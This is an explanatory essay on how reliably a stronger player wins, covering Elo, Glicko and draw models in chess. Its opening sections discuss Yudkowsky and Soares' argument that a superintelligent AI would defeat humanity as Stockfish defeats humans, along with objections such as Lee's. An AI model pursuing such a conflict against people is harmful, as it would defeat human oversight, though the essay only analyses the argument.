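# How reliably does the stronger player win? Ratings, draws, luck and skill ceilings

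## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A rating system gives each player a number, estimated from past results, that represents the player's strength relative to the pool they played in. Chess federations and online game servers use the difference between two players' numbers, the rating gap, to forecast results. The wider the gap, the more points the higher-rated player is expected to score against the lower-rated one. The forecast uses only earlier results, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which openings the players favour, or even the rules of the game.

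The accuracy of such forecasts varies widely from game to game. A strong chess program beats an amateur practically every time, while a professional poker player can easily lose a single hand to a casual player. Draws, luck, hidden information and limits on how well anyone can play all make the stronger player less certain to win. The subject belongs mostly to statistics and game theory, but AI risk researchers also study it, because a well-known argument in their field uses a chess program's victory over a human as a model for a conflict between people and a much more capable machine.

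### The argument from chess

Stockfish, a free chess program, has a rating of about 3653, according to Jacobs in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game*. That is nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player in history. A novice playing Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be very confident that it will win.

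Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, built an argument on this observation in two blog posts of October 2008. One of them, *Expected Creative Surprises*, explains why a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves. If Yudkowsky could predict the move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, in every position, he could make those moves himself and play at least as well as Kasparov. He can guess that Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov will not walk into a checkmate on the next move. But he cannot work out the actual moves from such guesses without becoming a much better player.

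A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, a short statement of this idea on the explanatory website Arbital, noticed a small gap in it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, ran a program, so a person with paper and enough time could work through the program by hand and predict every move. The principle therefore concerns what a weaker player can foresee unaided, in the time a game allows.

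The other post, *Belief in Intelligence*, is about what it means to believe that one player is better without being able to tell good moves from very good ones. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. In any given position, Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for either man, whichever looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov is stronger therefore changes his prediction of the result but not of any particular move. He puts more probability on a Kasparov win than on a draw or a win for Mr. G, and the result can prove him wrong.

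Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue that a belief about the result of a chess game is more than the sum of beliefs about the moves, even though the moves settle the result. He imagines writing down, for every position, the probability he gives to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and having a computer pick moves at random with those probabilities. He calls this player RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". On every turn he has the same expectations about RYK's move as about Kasparov's, yet he expects to beat RYK easily and to lose badly to Kasparov.

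Suppose the novice notices a possible queen sacrifice in each of twenty positions and gives it a 5 percent chance of being played each time, but the sacrifice works in only one of them. Kasparov plays it only in that position. RYK also plays about one sacrifice per twenty positions, but the computer picks the position at random, so nineteen times in twenty the sacrifice just loses a queen. The novice's 5 percent is an accurate frequency for both opponents, but Kasparov knows when the sacrifice is sound and the novice does not.

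Yudkowsky later called this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a person of amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." As an opponent gets stronger, the weaker observer grows less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome. The essay also explains why a surprising move from Deep Blue should worry the observer. Deep Blue plays the move it thinks has the highest chance of winning, so if it plays a move the observer thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above every alternative, including the observer's favourite. The move is therefore probably better than it looks, whereas a surprising move from a randomised copy of Deep Blue is probably bad.

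This inference works only for someone who already trusts Deep Blue's estimates above his own. Beginners often surprise their opponents too, usually by blundering, so confidence in the result has to come from something other than the moves.

Some readers doubted that this was remarkable. One commented under a repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, that nobody can call a single coin toss, yet anybody can predict that many tosses will come out about half heads, and a coin has no intelligence. But that prediction follows directly from the probabilities of the single tosses, whereas the RYK case shows that a forecast of Kasparov's win does not follow from the novice's probabilities for single moves.

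A better objection came from a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence*, who gave the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is easy to predict, but the times when the heating will switch on are not, because they depend on the weather and on how many people come in. The commenter's explanation is that a control system picks its actions, moment by moment, according to whether they bring the result closer, and that drivers, chess champions and thermostats all do this. That seems right, and it removes some of the mystery. The thermostat example also shows a condition that is harder to see in chess. The thermostat holds the room at 20°C only if the heater is powerful enough for the weather, so even a good thermostat fails when the windows are open in January.

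### From Stockfish to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, apply this argument to superintelligence, by which they mean machine intelligence that surpasses humanity collectively at almost every mental task. They think such a system would defeat people as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players. An online supplement to the book, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, begins with the chess program Stockfish 17. They cannot predict its moves, but they can predict that it would beat them. They extend this to AIs acting in the real world, arguing that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

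Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the book's distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Predicting the path a system takes is a hard call because small changes can alter it completely, but predicting where the system ends up can be an easy call. For example, you can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt without predicting how its molecules will move, and that Stockfish will beat you without predicting its moves.

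The journalist Timothy B. Lee does not think the chess comparison carries over to AI. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he notes that both chess players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal material. He argues that even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive under those conditions, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Lee's general point is serious, but his claim about small differences is doubtful for chess itself, because a small difference between very strong players mostly produces draws.

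### What the forecast depends on

Yudkowsky's example outside chess is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns his friend will make, but he can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they started. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he says this prediction requires knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city.

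In a game, the rules set the aim, and people who play each other generally want to win. Engines do too, in the thin sense of "wanting" that Yudkowsky and Soares use. As Lawfare quotes them, they will describe Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. Predicting the winner then requires evidence that one side is stronger and a contest in which strength decides the result. People who use the chess example tend to treat these two requirements as one, because a game between an engine and a novice clearly meets both.

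Evidence of strength is usually a record of results, and for chess engines that record is overwhelming. The World Computer Chess Championship held its last edition in October 2024 because, according to the organisers quoted in Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, "top programs are unbeatable by humans". Ratings turn such records into numbers. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a modest amateur, uses ratings to estimate a 1 in 500 chance of beating a master rated 2200 and a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen. Stockfish 14, at an estimated 3549, is rated about 700 points above Carlsen. titotal warns that these estimates are crude for very large gaps, and jokes that the real odds against Carlsen would depend more on whether he was drunk. When the skill gap is extreme, most of the remaining doubt concerns events like this, which the rating model leaves out.

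No comparable record exists for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. Evidence of strength would have to come from performance at other tasks, and we would need an argument that this performance carries over to the conflict.

The other requirement concerns the contest, including its boundaries. The forecast that Stockfish will beat the novice depends on their playing chess and doing nothing else. *Logical game*, an entry in the same family of essays, contrasts chess played within its rules with chess in the real world, where one player might bribe, drug or shoot the other. The novice could also unplug the engine. The limits apply to the engine as well. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) writes that the novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

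The real disagreement between Lee and the book is whether strength counts for more or less without those boundaries. A larger space of possible actions gives a clever player more room to find something its opponent never considered. It also tends to bring in chance, concealment and unequal starting positions, which can protect the weaker side.

### Tic-tac-toe, and four ways of doing well

Tic-tac-toe is the simplest game in which evidence of strength barely helps predict the result. If the first player takes a corner, the second must take the centre, out of eight remaining squares, to avoid a forced loss. If the first player then takes the opposite corner, the second must take a side square, because taking a corner lets the first player threaten two lines at once. A child who completes her own lines, blocks her opponent's and has learned a few traps like these will draw every game, however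 intelligent her opponent. *What is Vinge's principle?* calls this a "ceiling" on how well anyone can play, and the Arbital version of the principle accordingly covers only domains too complicated for perfect play.

Perfect play never worsens the result a player can force from the current position, so a player who can force a win keeps the win, and one who can force only a draw keeps the draw. The game value is the result when both sides play perfectly, which for tic-tac-toe is a draw. Expected score is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Win probability is the chance of winning outright, and it is lower than the expected score whenever draws are possible. The chance of not losing is the chance of a win or a draw. When a perfect tic-tac-toe player meets the careful child, her chance of not losing is 100 percent, her expected score is one half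 and her win probability is zero. A spectator who expects her to win because she plays perfectly has confused the chance of not losing with the win probability.

These figures differ in chess because games can be drawn. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, met Stockfish in a match of 100 games from the normal starting position. According to *Stockfish (chess)*, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It therefore averaged 0.64 points per game, won 28 percent of the games and avoided defeat in all of them. Which figure best measures how reliably AlphaZero came out on top depends on whether a draw counts as a success, a failure or half a win. AlphaZero could still lose, as it did in 24 of a further 1,200 games from fixed openings.

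Perfect play guarantees a player at least the game value, but two perfect players can differ in how much more they get from opponents who make mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, both the corner and the centre are perfect first moves, but the corner leaves the opponent one safe reply out of eight and the centre leaves four. Against an opponent who replies at random, the corner opening produces a winning position seven times in eight, and the centre opening only half the time. A writer on Lichess, an online chess server, similarly complains that solving chess by sorting every move into win, draw or loss is little help in choosing a practical move, because a lost position may still contain a line that a human opponent will get wrong.

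A player can be far stronger than everyone it meets without being perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish overrates a material advantage that leads only to a draw, though it still easily beats any human. Knowing how a player compares with its opponent or with perfect play does not by itself settle how often somebody wins.

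### Three contests

When a modern engine plays an amateur, its expected score, win probability and chance of not losing are all close to 1. The skill gap is huge, chess has no dice, and the amateur will make mistakes that the engine can exploit. Yudkowsky and Soares have this case in mind, and an engine win is among the safest predictions in games.

When the same engine plays an equally strong one, alternating colours, its expected score is one half by symmetry. Its probability of winning is much lower, since games between top engines often end in draws. Both engines are therefore likely to avoid losing, so the fact that an engine almost never loses is weak evidence that it will win.

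A poker expert playing a single hand against an amateur has a close to even chance of winning it. Ties hardly matter, and the expert's greater skill would become clear over a few thousand hands. But in one hand, the cards affect the result much more than her skill does, and the amateur may be dealt better ones.

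## How a rating gap becomes an expected score

Chess has a standard formula that converts the rating gap between two players into the stronger player's expected score. Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, began developing it in 1959, and FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. Journalists have also applied it to American football teams. Because the formula gives only an expected score, estimating the separate chances of a win and a draw requires another model.

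### Strengths and odds

Suppose every player has a positive number, a strength, and that the odds in any game are the ratio of the two players' strengths. A player of strength 3 then has odds of 3 to 1 against a player of strength 1 and wins three games in four. In general, A beats B with probability

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the two strengths. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model after the two authors who published it in 1952. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo had already set it out in 1928, in a work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

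Raw strengths are awkward, since a champion's would be many thousands of times a beginner's. A rating R puts the strength s on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying the strength by ten adds 400 points:

R = 400 × log10(s) + constant

Solving this for s, substituting into the win probability and dividing top and bottom by s_A makes the constant cancel. What remains depends only on the rating gap, A's rating minus B's:

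E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Bradley and Terry's model covers wins and losses. Chess federations use the same curve for the expected score E, which also takes in draws.

The 400 in the formula is a convention. The course notes for University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explain that American players were already grouped into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a player one class above an opponent to score about three points out of four. With 400 in the formula, a 200-point gap gives an expected score of 0.76, close to that target.

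The same notes use an example from cricket and baseball to show why a ratio of strengths might be the right thing to use. Two opponents meet in a series of exchanges, and in each one either of them may play well or badly. The contest continues until only one of them plays well in an exchange, and that player wins. A player's strength is the odds of playing well in a single exchange. If A plays well 90 percent of the time and B 80 percent, those odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, and A's odds of winning the contest are exactly 9 to 4. Chess between careful players is somewhat similar, because the game stays level until one of them makes a mistake.

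### Elo's bell curve

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, instead assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, following the normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 200 points. The stronger player's expected score is then the chance that they outperform the weaker player in a given game. The difference between the two performances is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points, so a 200-point gap is about 0.7 standard deviations.

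He acknowledged that the assumption was about an abstraction, performance in a single game, which nobody can measure objectively. He also repeated Henri Poincaré's joke that everyone believes in the normal distribution, mathematicians because they think it is an observed fact and observers because they think it is a theorem.

| Rating gap | Odds in the strength model | Expected score, strength model | Expected score, Elo's normal curve |
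|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

Most people now use "the Elo formula" to mean the logistic formula, the one with the 400 in it, and the Buffalo notes treat it as Elo's original. FIDE's regulations (2023) still use the version based on the normal distribution. Their conversion table matches the one in Elo's book, with an expected score of 0.92 for a 400-point rating gap.

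The logistic and normal curves never differ by much more than one percentage point, so for most purposes the choice between them hardly matters. It matters a great deal for the underdog's chances when the rating gap is large. With a gap of 800 points, the weaker player can expect about one point per 100 games on the logistic curve and one per 430 on the normal curve. With a gap of 1,200, the figures are one per 1,000 and one per 90,000.

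### A rating update by hand

Elo's system corrects a rating by comparing the forecast with the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

A player rated 1600 who meets one rated 1800 is 200 points behind, so her expected score is 0.24. If she wins and K is 20, she gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points. Her opponent had an expected score of 0.76 and scored nothing, so he loses 15.2. Their new ratings are about 1615 and 1785. She would have gained 5.2 points from a draw and lost 4.8 from a defeat.

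If 0.24 is her average score against such opponents, these gains and losses cancel over many games and her rating stays near 1600. If she is better than that, she gains more than she loses, and her rating rises until the forecasts match her results. K limits how fast this correction happens.

The K-factor, K, sets how much one result changes a rating. With a large K, a rating follows an improving player quickly but also jumps after a few lucky results. With a small K, it is steadier but slower to respond. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games and for juniors rated below 2300. Most other players have a K of 20, and anyone who has ever reached 2400 has a K of 10. Two opponents can therefore have different Ks. Had the 1600 player been a newcomer, she would have gained 30.4 points while her opponent still lost 15.2, adding 15.2 points to the pool.

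### Ten to one, twice over

Suppose A is a 10 to 1 favorite over B, and B is a 10 to 1 favorite over C. In the strength model, A is ten times as strong as B and B is ten times as strong as C, so A is a hundred times as strong as C and the odds between them are 100 to 1. On the rating scale, the two gaps of 400 add up to 800, which gives A an expected score of 0.99 against C, even if they have never met. Because rating gaps add, a federation can forecast games between players from different countries, provided that chains of common opponents link them.

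It is also an assumption, and no number of games between A and B or between B and C can confirm it. On Elo's normal curve, odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 378 points, and doubling the gap to about 755 points gives A odds of about 260 to 1 against C. Both curves fit the two sets of results perfectly, but their odds for A against C differ by a factor of more than two. Both also assume that the game is transitive, so no set of ratings can describe a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

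Neither curve ever reaches an expected score of 100 percent. On the logistic curve, each extra 400 points divides the underdog's odds by ten. A perfect record therefore doesn't determine a rating. Elo's formula for measuring a performance gives no finite rating for a player who scored 100 percent, so FIDE enters a notional gap of 800 points. Ignoring draws, an engine rated 400 points above a master would win 20 games out of 20 about 15 percent of the time. It would do so 82 percent of the time with a gap of 800 points, and almost always with a gap of 1,600. Such a record is some evidence against a gap of 400, but it is nearly useless for choosing between 800 and 1,600.

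Forecasts for enormous gaps are therefore extrapolations from games between players much closer in strength. For example, titotal's estimate of a 1 in 24,000 chance against Carlsen corresponds to a gap of about 1,750 points on the logistic curve, but on the normal curve the same gap gives a chance of about 1 in 3 billion. Testing which is closer would take more games than anyone will play. Elo noted that large errors in long series of scientific measurements occur more often than the normal distribution predicts, which is a reason to distrust the smaller figure. A champion's very bad days might well be more common than the normal curve predicts too.

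### Numbers that belong to a pool

The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any forecast. Elo kept 2000 as the upper level for a strong club player because American players were used to it, and he said other numbers would have worked as well. Regan and Haworth (2011) note in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* that the numbers therefore have no absolute meaning.

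Ratings can be compared only between players linked by games, directly or through other players. The Buffalo notes give the example of their author, an International Master with a FIDE rating of 2372, and the Buffalo Bills football team, which had a rating of 1704 on a scale that imitates Elo's. Those two ratings can't be compared. Scales also differ within chess, and he estimates that ratings on the website Chess.com run more than 200 points above FIDE's.

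Chess engines raise the same difficulty. In 2003 the statistician Jeff Sonas looked at a Swedish list that ranked programs on 90,000 games they had played against each other, and asked how such a ranking relates to strength against people. Top programs still earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs. The exact size of the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen, nearly 800 points, is therefore unreliable, though Stockfish is clearly stronger.

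Regan and Haworth tried to measure playing strength independently of the rating pool by having a strong program, Rybka 3, evaluate the moves of players at each rating level. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2700 chose the program's preferred move 56 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for players rated about 2000. They also examined games from the late 1970s and early 1990s and found that the quality of play at a given rating had stayed quite constant. Those earlier games came only from players rated 2200 or higher, so the finding is limited to masters.

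### When strength is poorly known

According to the Buffalo notes, Elo compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on rough water with a yardstick tied to a rope swaying in the wind. Yet his formula treats a rating based on five games the same as one based on five hundred. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, considers this the fundamental weakness of Elo's system.

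Mark Glickman's own system, Glicko, gives each rating a rating deviation (RD), the standard deviation of the uncertainty about the player's strength. In a worked example in doc.surf's *glicko rating system*, a player rated 1500 with an RD of 50 should have a real strength between 1402 and 1598, at 95 percent confidence. The RD shrinks as results come in and grows while the player is away. Under the original rule, recorded in *glicko boost*, the RD becomes √(RD² + c²) after each period, where c is a constant, up to a maximum of 350. With c at about 63, a player with an RD of 50 who stops competing reaches 350 after about 30 periods, when her strength is as uncertain as a newcomer's.

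Uncertainty about the rating gap lowers the favourite's expected score because the curve flattens near the top. If the gap is certainly 400 points, the favourite's expected score is 0.91. If the gap is equally likely to be 100 or 700 points, it is still 400 on average, but the expected score falls to 0.81, the average of 0.64 and 0.98. Compared with a 400-point gap, an extra 300 points adds only 0.07, while losing 300 points takes away 0.27.

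Glicko approximates this averaging by shrinking the gap before putting it into Elo's formula. It multiplies the gap by

g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²(RD_A² + RD_B²)/π²), with q = ln(10)/400

When both players have an RD of 50, g is 0.98 and the 400-point favourite keeps an expected score of 0.90. If one of them is a newcomer with an RD of 350, g falls to 0.67 and the expected score to 0.82. Because g is always positive, the favourite's expected score stays above one half, but it moves closer to one half as either player's rating becomes less certain.

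### Do favourites score what the formula promises?

In *The Elo rating system*, Sonas (2011) analysed 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010 and found that favourites scored less than FIDE's table predicted. Players with a 240-point advantage scored 76 percent instead of the predicted 80, and those with a 180-point advantage scored 70 percent instead of 73. The shape of the curve was fine, because the forecasts matched the results closely once Sonas multiplied every gap by five-sixths. The match held even at gaps of 700 to 900 points, where favourites scored between 98 and 100 percent.

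The shortfall then grew. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, reports that 200-point favourites scored 68 percent over the previous five years, compared with the 76 percent given in the table. The errors were larger among lower-rated players. Players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8 percent against opponents rated near 1400, but they scored 19 percent. Between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in performance were only about 60 percent of the published rating gaps.

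Sonas concluded that the ratings had spread too far apart and that the curve was not to blame. He attributes the spread mainly to the way FIDE calculated a newcomer's first rating. Many newcomers, often children, started with ratings below their real strength and took points from established opponents. Those opponents were then underrated themselves and took points from the next people they played, so the error spread up the list. Players whose first rating fell in the 1100s between 2010 and 2013 gained an average of 22 points over their next 15 games, as one would expect if those first ratings were too low. Noise in the ratings, which Glicko corrects for, probably also explains part of the shortfall, because a gap between noisy ratings tends to overstate the real one.

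In March 2024 FIDE moved every rating below 2000 two-fifths of the way towards 2000, so that 1000 became 1400 and 1900 became 1940. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) applied a similar adjustment to 7.67 million games from 2016 to 2023 and fitted a model to them. For players rated 2100 and 1900, Milvang's published program gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.78 with white and 0.72 with black. The average, 0.75, is very close to the 0.76 from the formula, which does not include colour. This is weaker support for the formula than it seems, because the adjustment was meant to bring such games into line with the table.

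There is less evidence from games played after the change. According to the Buffalo notes, in games from July to December 2024 the share of moves matching an engine's first choice rose with players' ratings in an almost perfectly straight line, which it had not done before. That suggests the new ratings track quality of play better, but it doesn't measure how often favourites score.

### The 400-point rule

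When it updates ratings, FIDE has long treated any gap above 400 points as a gap of exactly 400. This has capped the favourite's expected score at 0.92, so a grandmaster with a K of 10 has gained at least 0.8 points for any win. The old American version of Elo's method had a similar cut-off at 350 points. Elo admitted that it introduced a bias but thought the bias tolerable.

The bias drew public attention in September 2025, when Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won 11 games out of 11 against players rated no higher than 2250 and gained nine rating points (*October 2025 FIDE Ratings*, 2025). He needed the games to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger, and wasn't after the points. FIDE changed the rule anyway, from 1 October. The cap remains for players rated below 2650, but the full gap now always counts for "players rated 2650 and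 above". Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, treats a player rated exactly 2650 as unaffected, but the regulation's wording includes him.

For the roughly 70 grandmasters concerned, FIDE's table gives an expected score of 1.0 at any gap above 735 points. A grandmaster rated 2650 who meets a 1900 player now gains nothing by winning, loses 5 points for a draw and loses 10 for a defeat. Under this rule, Nakamura soon lost 3.4 points despite scoring 5.5 out of 6 at a tournament in Canada, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). The cap still applies to the amateur's calculation, at least on a literal reading, so a player with a K of 20 who loses to a grandmaster across such a gap loses 1.6 points that the grandmaster does not gain.

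Neither version matches the results. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000, according to figures that Sonas supplied for Friedel's article. That is 96.5 percent, well above the old ceiling of 92 but short of 100. The logistic formula gives a slightly higher score, at least 0.97, because every gap exceeded 600 points. The opponents' ratings date from before the 2024 correction, so many of the amateurs were probably underrated. Sonas suggested that a cap at 500 or 600 points, which would put the favourite's expected score at 0.96 or 0.98, would have fit the results better.

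## Splitting the expected score into wins, draws and losses

A player 100 points ahead has an expected score of 0.64, which could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws. To tell these apart, a forecaster also has to know how often the games end in draws.

### One equation and a ceiling

Since a draw is worth half a win,

expected score = win probability + half the draw rate

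If E is the stronger player's expected score and D is the draw rate, she wins E − D/2 of her games and loses 1 − E − D/2. Suppose E is 0.64. If 10 percent of the games are drawn, she wins 59 percent and loses 31 percent. If 70 percent are drawn, she wins 29 percent and loses 1 percent. Elo's system would give her the same rating in both cases, although she loses far more often in the first.

The stronger player's share of losses can't fall below zero, so the draw rate can't exceed 2(1 − E), where E is her expected score. With an expected score of 0.64, the maximum is 72 percent. AlphaZero reached that maximum in its match against Stockfish, drawing 72 of 100 games and losing none.

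The same inequality limits the expected score when draws are common, since E can't exceed 1 − D/2. Two players who draw half their games can't have expected scores further apart than 0.75 and 0.25. If they draw 95 percent, the better player's expected score is at most 0.525, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 17 points on Elo's curve. If a rating list puts them 100 points apart, the formula gives the favourite an expected score of 0.64. With a K of 10, she then loses 1.4 points every time they draw, which is nearly every game, so her rating falls towards her opponent's even if she is the better player.

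### The draw rate hidden in Elo's update

Elo never specified how often draws should happen. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked backwards from his update rule to find probabilities of wins, draws and losses under which the rule gives a standard statistical estimate of the players' strengths. If E is the stronger player's expected score, she wins with probability E², draws with probability 2E(1 − E) and loses with probability (1 − E)². These are the probabilities for a game made of two independent halves, each of which she wins with probability E, where winning both halves wins the game and winning one each is a draw.

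With E at 0.64, this gives 41 percent wins, 46 percent draws and 13 percent losses. It also implies that two equal players draw half their games, whether they are beginners or grandmasters. Szczecinski and Djebbi tried the idea on ten seasons of English Premier League football, where about a quarter of matches are drawn. Forecasts that used the built-in 50 percent did particularly badly, and lowering the draw rate improved them.

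### Davidson's draw term

The statistician R. R. Davidson published a model with an adjustable draw rate in 1970. It starts from the strength model, in which A's odds against B are s_A to s_B, and adds a third term for the draw:

win = s_A / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

draw = ν√(s_A s_B) / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

loss = s_B / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

The number ν (the Greek letter nu) is zero or more, and statisticians estimate it from results. When ν is zero, the model has no draws and reduces to the strength model. Two equal players draw a share ν/(2 + ν) of their games, which is one third when ν is 1 and one half when ν is 2. As the gap widens, the larger strength grows faster than the square-root term, so draws become rarer. When ν is 1, the draw rate falls from 33 percent between equals to 22 percent at a gap of 400 points and 9 percent at 800.

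In this model the ratio of wins to losses is always s_A to s_B, whatever the value of ν. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, objects to this with an example of two players who play 72 games. If one wins 48 and loses 24, Davidson's method estimates that she is twice as strong as her opponent, a gap of 120 rating points. If she wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, the score is again 48 to 24, but the estimate rises to four times as strong, a gap of 241 points. Edwards thinks this is backwards, because many draws suggest that the players are close in strength. He would estimate strengths from the scores first and fit the draw parameter afterwards.

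The dispute is partly about how to define strength. In Elo's model the rating gap determines each player's expected share of the points, while in Davidson's it determines each player's chance of winning a game that isn't drawn. The two definitions agree when there are no draws and differ more as draws become more common, so when draws occur, a 100-point gap means different things in the two models.

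### Why one draw parameter is not enough

Davidson's formula has a more practical defect for chess, since its draw rate depends only on the rating gap. Chess players draw more often as they get stronger, mainly because they make fewer mistakes, but the formula gives two club players rated 1500 the same draw rate as two grandmasters rated 2700. According to Agresti (1992), Davidson illustrated the model with a preference experiment on 30 secretaries, in which a tie meant having no preference. Nobody would expect such ties to become more common as the products improved.

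Ben-Moshe and Genesove examined 3.9 million classical games played from 2015 to 2023 between players rated at least 1500 (*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, 2026). Draws became less common as the rating gap widened, as in Davidson's model, but more common as the two players' average rating rose. Mark Glickman, who devised Glicko, found the same rise with average rating in 19,453 games between masters no more than 200 points apart (*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, 2025). An older alternative to Davidson's model, which makes a game a draw unless one player outperforms the other by some threshold, can't explain this rise because it also uses only the gap.

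### Glickman's model

Glickman's solution is to let the draw term grow with the players' average strength. He puts each strength on a natural-log scale and calls it θ (theta), so that

rating = 1500 + 173.7 × θ

A player rated 1500 has a θ of 0 and a player rated 2500 has a θ of 5.76. Let m be the average of the two players' θs. Each result gets a weight:

weight of a win for A = exp(θ_A + c)

weight of a win for B = exp(θ_B − c)

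weight of a draw = exp(β₀ + (1 + β₁)m)

The probability of each result is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The term c, the advantage of moving first, equals (α₀ + α₁m)/4 if A plays White and minus that amount if B does, so the advantage can also grow with strength.

The four remaining parameters are the same for every pair of players. β₀ sets how often players rated 1500 draw, and β₁ sets how quickly draws become more common above that rating. If β₁ and the colour terms are zero, the model is Davidson's, with ν equal to exp(β₀). Colour aside, the ratio of wins to losses is still exp(θ_A − θ_B), so raising the draw rate reduces wins and losses by the same proportion.

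Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. He compared versions using a measure of fit on which lower is better and a difference of about 3 already favours one model. The full model scored 43,821, and the version with a constant draw parameter scored 44,553. The fitted β₁ was 0.12, which is a gentle slope. Two players rated 1500 draw 24 percent of their games and two rated about 1850 draw 28 percent. (The paper prints 49 percent for the stronger pair, but its own formula gives 28.)

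### Correspondence chess

Draws are most common in correspondence chess, where players may take days or weeks over a move and usually consult engines. About 95 percent of games between the top players are drawn. Their ratings under an Elo-style system had stagnated, and in 2021 the International Correspondence Chess Federation asked Glickman for a replacement. He describes the new system in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025).

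He used 392,658 games that 8,976 players completed between January 2016 and March 2022. The system updates every player's θ each quarter, and he chose the parameters that best predicted the results of the last five quarters, β₀ = 0.353 and β₁ = 0.570. With these values, two players rated 1500 draw with probability 0.416, and two rated 2500 draw with probability 0.950.

The increase appears in the raw results as well as in the model. Glickman sorted 17,414 of the games by White's strength. Players drew 47 percent of the games in the weakest third, 78 percent in the middle third and 87 percent in the strongest.

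If a player rated 1600 faces one rated 1500 and White has no advantage, their θs are 0.576 and 0, which average 0.288. A win has weight exp(0.576) = 1.78, a loss has weight exp(0) = 1, and a draw has weight exp(0.353 + 1.570 × 0.288) = 2.24. The weights add up to 5.02, so the stronger player wins 35 percent of the games, draws 45 percent and loses 20 percent.

If both players are rated 1,000 points higher, the weights become 562 for a win, 316 for a loss and about 18,870 for a draw. The 2600 player then wins 3 percent of the games, draws 96 percent and loses 2 percent (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

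| Game | Parameters | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 v 1500 | best fit | 35.5% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 0.58 |
| 2600 v 2500 | best fit | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 0.51 |
| 1600 v 1500 | adopted by the federation | 25.5% | 60.2% | 14.3% | 0.56 |
| 2600 v 2500 | adopted by the federation | 12.7% | 80.1% | 7.2% | 0.53 |

In every row the gap is 100 points and the stronger player wins 1.78 games for each one she loses. With the best-fitting parameters, the 1600 player wins about one game in three and the 2600 player about one in 35. The 2600 player also loses far less often than the 1600 player. Every expected score is below the 0.64 that Elo's curve gives for 100 points, because Glickman's scale fixes the ratio of wins to losses for a given rating gap.

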